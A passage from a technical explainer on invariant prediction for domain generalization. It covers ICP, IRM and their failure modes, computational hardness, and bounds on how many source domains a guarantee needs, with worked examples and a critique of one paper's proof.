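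One experiment on rotated and coloured digits tested how much enforcing invariance reduces accuracy. It compared MESSI with CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across all sources, and increased the number of sources while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. CORAL's accuracy first rose and then fell from its peak, by 2.6 percentage points with weak matching and by 7.9 points with matching 500 times as strong. MESSI's accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Having fewer examples per source may explain part of the decline, but not why it was so much larger with stronger matching.

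The evidence for alignment within subsets is less clear. On PACS, the same network reached 89.1% without alignment and 87.1% when it aligned all domains. Aligning only the selected subsets gave 89.0%, no better than no alignment. The full method reached 90.9%, but only with two extra penalties that make the routing more clear-cut and balance the load among the experts.

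## How do algorithms look for invariant features, and when do they pick the wrong ones?

The guarantees so far apply once we know which features are invariant. Without a causal graph, the obvious way to find out is to check which subsets of the features predict the label in the same way in all the sources. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this idea into a statistical procedure with a guarantee.

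### Invariant causal prediction

The procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that the label depends on that subset in the same way in every source.
2. Keep the subsets that pass, meaning that the test doesn't reject the hypothesis.
3. Return the features that all of these subsets have in common.

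For linear models, the hypothesis is that the same coefficients fit every source, and that the remaining noise is independent of the chosen features and has the same distribution in every source. The faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every source. In their gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments with knockouts than in those without, so the empty subset failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene. The second gene is therefore a possible cause of the first gene's activity, but ICP returns it only if every subset without it fails.

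Suppose that no source alters the label's own mechanism and that each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. Then

P(every returned feature is a parent of the label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because the set of true parents is invariant, so it passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing sets can contain only true parents. With ten features, ICP runs 1,024 tests, and some may give wrong results, but the guarantee depends only on the test of the true parents.

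The user doesn't need to know what changed between the sources. The user can even split a single dataset into artificial domains, as long as the label doesn't influence the variable used for the split. For example, splitting patients by year of birth is safe, but splitting them by the severity of a symptom can destroy the invariance.

### Why ICP often returns few features or none

ICP's guarantee only rules out false causes, so an empty output always satisfies it. With a single source, the empty subset passes trivially and ICP returns nothing. With unlimited data, adding sources can enlarge the output but never shrink it, because each new source can only eliminate subsets.

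In the four-feature example, if the sources shift X1, X2 and X3, the subsets {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} pass, and ICP correctly returns the parents, X1 and X2. But if the sources shift only X3, all eight subsets without X3 pass, including the empty one, so ICP returns no features, however much data there is.

A parent appears in the output only if the test rejects every subset that omits it. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) notes that the chance of this happening depends on the sources, the sample size and the test, and that taking the intersection is often conservative. Redundant features make parents even more likely to be left out. If a table lists altitude from two maps that agree, subsets with either column alone can pass, and the intersection then contains neither.

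It can also happen that no subset passes, for instance because a hidden common cause shifts. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) follows the mathematical convention that the intersection of no sets is the full set, so the output in this case is every feature. That output is better read as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

### Invariant risk minimization

ICP doesn't suit images, where no single pixel causes the label, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose learning a representation φ instead of selecting features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is an optimization problem with two levels:

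minimize Σ R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

where w has the lowest risk of all classifiers on top of φ in every source e

Here R_e is the risk in source e. The outer level selects for accuracy, and the inner level requires the same classifier to be optimal in every source. For squared error and cross-entropy, this requirement means that the average label given φ(X) is the same in all sources, at least for values of φ(X) that occur in them.

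This problem is hard to solve directly because each candidate φ requires a separate optimization in every source. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the inner optimization with a penalty. They first considered the distance between w and each source's best classifier, but this distance can jump. If φ gives a spurious feature a tiny coefficient, the best classifier has a huge weight to compensate, and that weight disappears only when the coefficient is exactly zero. The slope of the risk with respect to w does not jump this way, and it is zero when w is optimal.

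One could still reduce the slope by scaling φ down and w up, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Fixing w = 1 prevents this and makes φ itself the predictor. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

Σ [R_e(φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·φ) at w = 1)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For squared error, the slope is zero when

E_e[(φ(X) − Y) · φ(X)] = 0

This means that multiplying all the predictions by a constant wouldn't reduce the risk in source e.

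A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how the penalty can work. The label Y has one cause, C, and one effect, Z:

C = noise with variance s

Y = C + noise with variance s

Z = Y + noise with variance 1

One source has s = 10 and the other has s = 20. With equal amounts of data from both, ordinary training predicts C/16 + 15Z/16, so it relies almost entirely on the effect. For a predictor aC + bZ, the slope is zero when

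s · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0

This can hold for two values of s only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Since a = 1 gives the lower risk, IRMv1 with a strong penalty finds the causal predictor from just two sources.

ICP fails on the same data. The variance of the label given C is 10 in one source and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects {C}, along with every other subset.

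In other cases, ICP's stricter test is an advantage. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a label Y that has variance 1 and an effect Z that equals Y/2 plus noise in one source and 2Y plus noise in the other. By coincidence, the best prediction of Y from Z is 0.4Z in both sources, so Z satisfies the IRM constraint. ICP rejects {Z} because the prediction errors have variance 0.8 in the first source and 0.2 in the second.

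A variant called risk extrapolation penalizes the variance of the risks across the sources. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that such variants aim to make the label's whole conditional distribution invariant, not only its mean. The penalty backfires when the noise differs between sources. In the example with C and Z, the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, while predicting Y = Z has a risk of 1 in both sources. No other linear combination of C and Z has equal risks, so a strong penalty leads to a predictor that uses only Z, the effect.

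### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, and flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one source and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of images in the target.

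| Method | Accuracy in the sources | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM did almost as well as a model that never saw the colours, but the comparison favoured it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that IRM's settings came from a search that used target data, while those for ordinary training were arbitrary. With random settings for both methods, IRM still had a much lower target loss than ordinary training. But the IRM model that scored best on the IRM training objective did worse on target data than a model that always predicts zero, halfway between the two labels.

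The results also depend on how one enforces the constraint. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two optimization methods for IRM on two versions of the coloured digits. With a simple penalty, IRM had a loss of 0.69 in both the sources and the target, the same as a model that always answers 50%. With the other method, its target loss was still 0.69 on one version but fell to 0.47 on the other. On that version, ordinary training had a target loss of 0.73 and an ideal invariant model had 0.24.

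### When spurious features outnumber the sources

Rosenfeld and colleagues study when IRM succeeds in a model where the label is +1 or −1 and the features are independent Gaussians given the label. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every domain. The other d_e features are spurious, and their means vary between domains. The learner has unlimited data from E sources and observes a one-to-one function of all the features, much as an image reflects both an animal's shape and its background.

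If this function is linear, the outcome depends on the number of sources:

- If E > d_e, then, apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a nonzero classifier uses only the invariant features.
- If E ≤ d_e and the sources' mean vectors for the spurious features are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower source risk than the best invariant predictor. The IRM objective then favours the wrong solution.

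In a simple example, one invariant feature has a mean equal to the label, and two spurious features have means of (2, 1) times the label in one source and (1, 2) times the label in the other. All the noise has variance one, and both labels are equally common. Neither spurious feature is stable, but their sum has a mean of three times the label in both sources. The same classifier is therefore optimal in both sources among those that use only this sum and the invariant feature. It errs in about 1% of cases, compared with 16% for the invariant feature alone. If the spurious features have means of (−2, −1) times the label in the target, this classifier, which is the IRM solution, errs in 93% of cases.

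A third source with means of (1, 1) times the label would rule out this solution, since the sum would have a different mean there. Risk extrapolation has the same problem with two sources, because the wrong classifier is equally accurate in both.

The sum of the spurious features can replace the invariant feature with an error of 1.7% in the source domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens more generally when the combined spurious signal is stronger than the invariant one. They expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious features than source domains.

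If the observed data are a nonlinear function of the features, extra sources may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that checks whether an example's spurious features are close to those typical of some source. If they are, it uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, it makes the same prediction as ordinary training. When the spurious features have noise of variance one and "close" means within a distance of √(ε·d_e), the share of source examples that count as far away is at most

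exp(−d_e(ε − 1)²/8), for ε between 1 and 2

With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. The predictor looks invariant in the sources, and its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. But in a target far from all the sources, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on almost every example. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, nearly all of its predictions are wrong.

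This proves that a bad solution exists and that the IRMv1 objective barely penalizes it, but it doesn't prove that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction works only if the sources barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize them. But Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the sources covered the whole range of possible targets, ordinary training would do just as well.

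### A failure that more sources can't fix

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of IRMv1 that persists with any number of similar sources. They reduce the coloured digits to two features, shape and colour, each +1 or −1 like the label. Shape differs from the label in 10% of cases in every domain. Colour differs from the label in 20% of cases in one source, 25% in the other and 90% in the target.

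The invariant predictor is the average label given the shape, which equals 0.8 times the shape. The original two-level IRM finds this predictor, but IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty predicts 0.96 when shape and colour are both +1, and 0.29 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. Reversing the signs of both features reverses the sign of the prediction.

Call these two predictions a and b, and let β be the rate at which colour differs from the label. The slope is zero when

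a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so a solution that works for two values of β works for all of them. One solution is a = b = 0.8, the invariant predictor, and another is a = b = 0. In the other two, one of a and b is 0.96 and the other is 0.29. Extra sources can't eliminate any of these four solutions. IRMv1 picks the one with the lowest source risk, which is the wrong one if β averages less than about 0.28 across the sources.

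The wrong solution satisfies IRMv1 because IRMv1 imposes only one equation per source, whereas invariance requires the average label to match at every value of the prediction. In the target, when shape and colour are both +1, the average label is 0, but the model predicts 0.96. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.98, but the model predicts 0.29. The first prediction is too high and the second is too low, and the two errors cancel in the equation.

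The table gives the loss, which is half the squared error:

| Predictor | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 has a higher target loss than ordinary training, but the first three predictors all give the same sign as the shape, so each is right 90% of the time in every domain. They differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same target loss, so the failure was milder in practice than the theory predicts.

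IRMv1 is also sensitive to sampling error. In another example, shape differs from the label in exactly 25% of cases in each of three sources, and an unlimited penalty gives the right predictor. If the rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour, the same penalty gives a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty can avoid this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its strength.

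Even the original IRM can pick the wrong predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which gives an invariant predictor on its own. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second has a lower loss in the sources, so IRM selects it, but its loss rises towards 0.50 in targets where its feature is more often zero, because a zero carries no information about the label.

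### Invariant in the sources but not in the target

The features that shift in the target may also not vary across the sources. Kostin and colleagues show this with the four-feature example. Suppose the two sources differ only in the constant m1, which shifts X1. In the target, X1, X2 and X3 all shift by t, as before.

Every subset that contains X1 is invariant across the sources, and no other subset is. The table shows the risks of the best source predictor for each of these eight subsets, worked out from the equations of the example:

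| Features | Source risk | Target risk | Target risk at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 + t² | 11.00 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| X1, X3 | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 1.67 |
| X1, X4 | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 1.67 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1/2 | 1/2 + t²/4 | 2.75 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| X1, X3, X4 | 2/5 | 2/5 + t²/25 | 0.76 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 1.33 |

ICP returns {X1}, the only feature that all eight subsets share. Its guarantee holds because X1 is a parent of the label. But a predictor that uses only X1 holds the average contribution of X2 fixed, so its risk grows without limit as X2 shifts. Of the eight subsets, {X1} gives the highest risk at every t.

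IRM and risk extrapolation have the opposite problem. They return the same predictor as ordinary training, because the predictor that uses all four features satisfies their constraints and has the lowest source risk. Group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest risk across the sources, also returns this predictor. This predictor's risk also grows without limit, though more slowly.

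A better algorithm couldn't solve this problem with the source data alone, because X3 and X4 play identical roles in both sources. Swapping their columns would leave both distributions unchanged. Yet of the sets {X1, X2, X3} and {X1, X2, X4}, only the second is invariant in the target. Telling them apart requires either knowing which mechanisms shift or having some target data. Kostin and colleagues therefore keep all eight subsets as candidates and use labelled target examples to choose among them.

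Kamath and colleagues prove that invariance carries over to unseen domains under a strong assumption about how domains vary. Features and labels must take finitely many values, and their probabilities must be analytic functions of some underlying parameters. Roughly, this means that the probabilities in any small region of parameter values determine the probabilities everywhere. For almost any choice of two or more sources, the original IRM constraint then allows the same predictors in the sources as in the whole family of domains. If the probabilities are merely continuous, this can fail even with infinitely many sources. The result also doesn't cover some special choices of sources, such as two that differ in only one of several parameters, as the sources in the four-feature example do.

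### The computational cost of the search

Even if the sources vary in the right ways, finding an invariant subset may take too long. With 30 features, ICP has to test more than a billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of difficulty in general, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

In linear prediction with two sources, even if we know all the variances and covariances exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether some subset of the features has the same best linear coefficients in both sources, not all of them zero. An algorithm that solved this problem in time polynomial in the number of features would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no such algorithm exists.

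The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether all of them can hold at once. Gu and colleagues convert any such list into two covariance matrices, with one invariant subset for each way of satisfying the conditions. An algorithm that detects invariant subsets would therefore also solve 3SAT.

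The problem stays hard even when a maximum invariant set exists, so that the sources determine the answer. A maximum invariant set is one to which we can't add any features that improve the predictions without losing invariance. The proof for this case uses a randomized conversion, so a fast algorithm would solve the other problems only with high probability. The problem also stays hard if each feature correlates with only a few others, or if every subset that isn't invariant gives clearly different predictions in the two sources.

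These are worst-case results, so particular datasets may still be easy. But the worst case is more serious here than in sparse regression, which predicts from a few of many features. Finding the best few features is also NP-hard, yet fast methods can still predict reasonably well without finding them. Gu and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm that searches for invariant predictors can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in general.

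Faster methods therefore need stronger assumptions or give up the guarantee. Anchor regression and related methods assume that mechanisms are linear and that shifts add to the variables. Another approach replaces the yes-or-no choice of each feature with a random choice, so that gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. Gu and colleagues report that this works well in practice, but there is no proof that it finds the best solution.

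Their own method adds a penalty to ordinary linear regression. It chooses coefficients β_j to minimize

(average source risk) + γ Σ w_j |β_j|

The weight w_j is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between the sources when the model includes feature j, so unstable features get a larger penalty. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training. A large enough γ gives the invariant predictor, provided the features satisfy certain structural conditions. A second setting controls how much computation is used to calculate the weights. More computation allows weaker conditions, and at the maximum setting the conditions are no stricter than those for an exhaustive search.

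Intermediate values of γ reduce the coefficients of unstable features without removing them entirely, a compromise similar to that of anchor regression.

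## How many source domains does a guarantee need?

The number of sources we need depends on how we assume the target is chosen. Under the population assumption, which Dong and colleagues also make, the sources and target are independent random draws from one population of domains, such as hospitals on a national register. The worst-case theorem instead uses the adversarial assumption that the target can be any domain in some family, including the one where the predictor does worst.

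*PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2023) gives an example where the two assumptions lead to very different answers. The example is a chain of 21 variables, the first of which always equals 1. In each domain, each of the other 20 is stuck at 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise copies the variable before it. The label is the last variable plus noise. In almost every domain, at least one variable is stuck, so the last variable is 0 and the label averages 0. The first variable then looks like an invariant set, because the label has the same distribution given its value in every domain we see. The label averages 1 only if all 20 variables copy, which happens in about one domain in a million.

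A random target is almost certainly not that domain, but an adversary would choose it. We would need about a million random sources to rule out the first variable, and each extra variable in the chain doubles that number.

### Why more examples don't replace more domains

Suppose a fifth of all hospitals use a scanner that makes some feature misleading. If we draw three hospitals at random, the chance that none of them has this scanner is 0.8³, or 51%. Collecting another million records from the same three hospitals doesn't change that. With 20 hospitals, the chance falls to about 1%.

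The same thing happens with averages. Let B be the variance of some quantity between hospitals and W its variance between patients in one hospital. If we average over E hospitals with n patients each, the variance of the result is

B/E + W/(En)

More patients shrink only the second term. With B = 1 and five hospitals, the variance never falls below 0.2.

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound on the number of training domains that any learning algorithm needs to reach a small excess error. The bound holds even with a large sample from each domain. They also report that on DomainBed, a standard collection of test datasets, accuracy in unseen domains kept rising as they added training domains.

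### A calculation with perfect tests

To see how many domains a search for invariant sets might need, suppose we can determine without error, for any subset of the features, whether the label's conditional distribution given that subset is the same in two domains. This amounts to having unlimited data from each source domain, so the only remaining uncertainty is which domains we happened to draw.

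The first source serves as the reference. A subset fails in another domain if the label's conditional distribution given that subset differs from the one in the reference. Take a subset that fails in more than a fraction ε of the population. The chance that it passes in all the other E − 1 sources is at most (1 − ε)^(E−1). With d features there are 2^d subsets, so the chance that any such subset survives is at most

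2^d · (1 − ε)^(E−1)

This is at most δ, for any δ up to 0.05, if

E ≥ (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every subset that is invariant across the sources fails in at most a fraction ε of new domains. For ten features, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 domains. As a check, 1,024 × 0.9^99 is about 0.03, which is below δ.

The table shows how the number changes, with δ = 0.05 throughout:

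| Candidate subsets | Sources for ε = 0.1 | Sources for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 30 | 300 |
| All subsets of 4 features | 58 | 577 |
| All subsets of 10 features | 100 | 993 |
| All subsets of 30 features | 238 | 2,380 |

The number of sources needed grows slowly with the number of subsets. Going from 10 features to 30 multiplies the number of subsets by about a million but raises the number of sources only from 100 to 238. The failure rate we're willing to accept matters much more. Even someone who knows the causal graph, and so has only one subset to check, needs 30 sources to confirm that that subset fails in at most a tenth of new domains.

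Common benchmarks have far fewer domains. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have four each and DomainNet has six, according to *NICO++*. Researchers usually hold out one domain as the target and train on the rest, which *NICO++* calls a compromise forced by the lack of domains. With three sources, a single subset fixed in advance could pass every test and still fail in up to 78% of new domains, at the same 95% confidence. With five sources, the figure is 53% for a single subset and 92% for a search through all subsets of ten features. It's also hard to name a population of domains from which photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings are a random sample.

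The guarantee covers each surviving subset separately. Ten surviving subsets could each fail in a different tenth of the population, so that every new domain has at least one subset that fails. The guarantee also limits only how often a subset fails, not how badly, so the predictor may make very large errors in the remaining ε of domains.

### Approximate invariance in linear models

Real tests are imperfect, and many methods learn continuous weights instead of choosing a subset. Parulekar and colleagues extend the argument to this case for linear structural causal models with n features. They assume that the label's parents are among the features and that interventions may change the features' equations but never the label's. The domains are again drawn at random.

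A representation here gives each feature a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weighted features. The representation is approximately invariant in a domain if rescaling the weighted features would hardly reduce the risk there. More precisely, the slopes of the risk with respect to the n scale factors must be close to zero, which is the IRMv1 condition with one slope per feature.

Each representation thus sorts the domains into those where it passes and those where it fails, just as a classifier sorts examples. We can then apply the usual theory of classification, with domains in place of examples. This theory measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The sum of the squared slopes is a polynomial of degree four in the weights, which limits the VC dimension to about n⁴. The number of sources needed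 is therefore of order

(n⁴ + log(1/δ))/ε

With that many source domains, a representation that is approximately invariant in all of them is also approximately invariant in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new domains. In the formal statement, all such representations are approximately invariant in a new domain simultaneously, but the proof, like the calculation with subsets, covers only one representation at a time.

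For ten features and ε = 0.1, n⁴/ε is 100,000, a thousand times the number for perfect tests. The n⁴ count is loose because ten weights have only 1,001 distinct products of up to four factors, but using 1,001 instead still suggests about 10,000 domains before any constant factor. If the domains differ only because someone fixed the values of the same k features, n⁴ becomes k⁴, so a table with 100 features needs far fewer sources if only three are ever fixed.

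Because the bound requires so many source domains, it doesn't need to assume faithfulness, which rules out coincidences such as two causal paths that cancel exactly. If two paths cancel in every source, a set of features may look invariant only because of the cancellation. But with many sources, the paths probably cancel in a random target too.

The bound looks pessimistic compared with the experiment in the same paper. Parulekar and colleagues simulated a seven-variable model with 3 to 20 source domains, 200,000 examples from each source, and 100 new domains. Most feature subsets that were approximately invariant in the sources stayed so in most new domains. They stayed invariant less often when the new domains came from a different population, in which the signs of the causal effects flipped at random. The pooled regression on all features almost never stayed invariant.

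### The domain shattering dimension

The guarantees so far concern invariance, but users care about error. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work with the error rate directly. Their only assumption about how the domains relate is that some predictor in the class has reasonably low error in all of them. They aim to find a predictor whose error exceeds a threshold τ in at most a small fraction of the population of domains.

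The number of sources this takes depends on the domain shattering dimension. A class of predictors shatters a set of domains, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has

error below τ − α in every domain of one group, and

error above τ in every domain of the other

The dimension is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters. With τ = 30% and α = 10%, for example, a class shatters two hospitals if it contains a predictor with an error below 20% in both, one with an error above 30% in both, and, for each hospital, one with an error below 20% there and above 30% in the other. Shattered domains are a problem because we can't infer anything about a predictor's error in some of them from a low error in the others.

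The algorithm is the one behind group distributionally robust optimization: choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case error across the sources. Write D for the dimension. If the best predictor's error is below τ − α everywhere, with some room for sampling error, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen predictor exceeds τ in at most a fraction

C · (D log²E + log(1/δ))/E

of the population, where C is a constant. Ordinary training may fail here. Suppose one predictor has an error of 30% in every domain, and another has no errors in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training prefers the second, because its average error is only 25%.

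Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (D + log(1/δ))/E, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. In their construction, most of the population is a single domain where every predictor in the class is perfect, so the learner gains nothing from seeing it. The rest consists of D rare domains, each with two possible versions, one of which has partly reversed labels. No predictor does well in both versions of a domain, and the learner can't know which version it faces until it has drawn that domain. The bound holds even if the learner receives the complete distribution of every source, so more examples per source can't reduce the number of sources needed below this bound.

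The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, because the lower bound applies to a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold. With τ = 30% and α = 10%, the lower bound shows that D domains are necessary for an error below about 22%, while the upper bound shows that they suffice for 30%. The lower bound needs the larger family because otherwise the learner may need no data at all. For example, if no two hospitals treat similar patients and we already know the family of possible hospitals, we can write down the predictor that is best in each.

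Dwork and colleagues prove that D is at most of order V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of the predictors, and that some classes reach this bound. So any class that can be learned from one domain can also be learned across domains, given enough of them. D can be much smaller than V if the domains are alike. If they fall into ten groups, and every predictor with an error near the threshold has a similar error across the domains in each group, then D is at most 10. Under mild covariate shift, one source may be enough. For example, if the labelling rule is fixed and every domain's feature density is within a factor of 0.9 to 1/0.9 of some common density, a predictor with 10% error in one domain has at most 12.4% error in any other.

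Computing D is about as hard as computing the VC dimension, and requires knowing the whole family of domains. The threshold τ is also the same for every domain, so if every model errs often at one hospital with blurry scanners, τ has to be raised for all the hospitals.

This result does not depend on whether the predictor uses causal features. A predictor that relies on a spurious feature still satisfies the guarantee if that feature causes errors in only a few domains. That may be acceptable to someone who deploys a model in hundreds of hospitals, but less so to patients at a hospital where it fails.

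### Fewer domains in exchange for more assumptions

Assumptions about how the domains differ can reduce the number of sources needed to two, even against an adversary. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which IRM needs more sources than there are spurious features. The learner has unlimited data from each source and observes a linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. Label frequencies are the same in every domain.

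Their first method, ISR-Mean, averages the positive examples in each source. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so any two averages differ only in spurious directions. With d_s spurious features, d_s + 1 sources give d_s differences, which in general cover all the spurious directions. The method then keeps only the directions in which the averages don't differ and fits an ordinary classifier on them. It needs as many sources as IRM, but it uses standard matrix calculations instead of an optimization that can get stuck.

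The second method, ISR-Cov, compares covariances. For the positive examples in source e, the covariance matrix is

Σ_e = σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ

where A and B describe how the invariant and spurious features enter the mixture, and σ_c² and σ_e² are their noise variances. If the spurious noise differs between two sources, subtracting one matrix from the other leaves

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀ

This difference contains every spurious direction, so ISR-Cov needs only two sources. With 1,000 spurious features, ISR-Mean needs 1,001 sources.

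In the earlier example where IRM failed, the sum of two spurious features looked invariant across two sources. ISR-Mean has the same problem because it uses only the difference between the sources' means, (1, −1). Now suppose the noise variance of both spurious features is 1 in the first source and 4 in the second. Each spurious feature's variance then differs by 3 between the sources, while the invariant feature's variance stays the same, so comparing the covariances identifies the invariant feature.

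This relies on the noise changing in every spurious direction. If only the first spurious feature became noisier, the second would show no difference and ISR-Cov would keep it as invariant. The model excludes this case by assuming that all spurious features in a domain have the same noise variance, which is hard to justify for real data. The methods also require the number of invariant directions, either given in advance or inferred from which differences are close to zero.

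Having more classes also reduces the number of source domains needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to k classes and lowers the requirement to about d_s/k + 1 sources, because each class supplies its own set of averages. With ten classes and 1,000 spurious features, the method needs about 101 sources. For regression, it needs d_s + 1.

In simulations with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal invariant predictor once it had six source domains, and ISR-Cov did so with two when the noise varied as assumed. Wang, Si and colleagues also applied the methods to the hidden layers of trained networks. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water, accuracy on the combination of bird and background classified least accurately rose from 63% with ordinary training to 76% with ISR-Mean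 and 82% with ISR-Cov. However, the two backgrounds served as the domains and both appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee for an unseen domain.

### Can a few very different domains replace many similar ones?

If two source domains can be enough when they differ in the right way, the size of their differences may matter more than the number of domains. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that when the shift between training domains is large, even ordinary training produces a predictor close to an invariant one.

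Their main theorems concern E domains, each with its own best predictor. Let α be an upper limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between any two of the domains. The theorems state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of these best predictors that are far from the learned one is at most

1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2E))

A larger α makes this smaller, which is the basis for the claim. But α is only an upper limit, so identical domains also satisfy the condition with a large α, and the formula can't show that actual differences between domains help.

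The proof also contains an error. It starts from Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the average error of any method of guessing which of several similar distributions produced the data. The bound here is 1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1), but in the next step Zheng and Teng use it as an upper bound.

A counterexample shows that the error can't be repaired. The features are ten coin tosses, and each of 1,000 domains has a different subset of the coins. A domain's best classifier predicts whether the number of heads in its subset is odd, and it is right 93% of the time. Any two of these classifiers disagree on exactly half of all cases. If a predictor disagrees with one of them on less than 20% of cases, it must therefore disagree with each of the others on more than 30%. So any predictor disagrees on at least 20% of cases with at least 999 of the 1,000 classifiers. The theorem for noisy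 yes-or-no labels allows at most 12%, with 95% confidence.

The experiments don't support the claim about ordinary training either. Zheng and Teng repeated the coloured-digits test with different sources. In the original sources, the colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of images, and ordinary training had a target accuracy of 28.3%. When they raised the second rate to 50%, accuracy rose to 49.5%. But ordinary training pools the sources, and equal numbers of images with rates of 10% and 50% have the same distribution as two identical sources with a rate of 30%. The improvement must therefore come from the colour being a worse predictor on average, not from the difference between the sources.

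Their regression example has the same explanation. The label has a cause and an effect, and the label's noise has variance 1. If the effect's noise variance averages c across the sources, ordinary training gives the effect a weight of 1/(1 + c). Two sources with effect noise variances of 0.1 and 1.9 give a weight of 1/2, and so do two identical sources with a variance of 1. A single source with a variance of 100 gives a weight of about 0.01.

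Methods that do compare domains need those domains to differ, but the direction of the differences matters more than their size. In ISR-Mean, a hundred sources whose averages all lie on one line reveal only one spurious direction, however far apart they are. In the four-feature example, two sources that differ only in X1 give no information about X3, however large the shift. Adding one source that shifts X1, X2 and X3 together rules out every feature subset except the two that are invariant in the target.

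A few well-chosen domains can replace many random ones. If X3 shifts in only 5% of domains, 20 random sources all miss the shift with probability 36%, while someone who suspects that its mechanism varies can look for a hospital where it does. But hand-picked sources are not a random sample, so the formula for E can no longer be used to predict how often a surviving subset will fail. A mechanism that nobody thought to vary may shift in most new domains.

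## Do invariant predictors beat ordinary training in practice?

In most published tests on real data, invariant predictors do no better than ordinarily trained ones, and often do worse. These results are consistent with the worst-case theorem, because each test uses one particular target domain and the theorem concerns the worst one. But they raise the question of how often real targets shift in the way that invariance protects against.

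### DomainBed and later image tests

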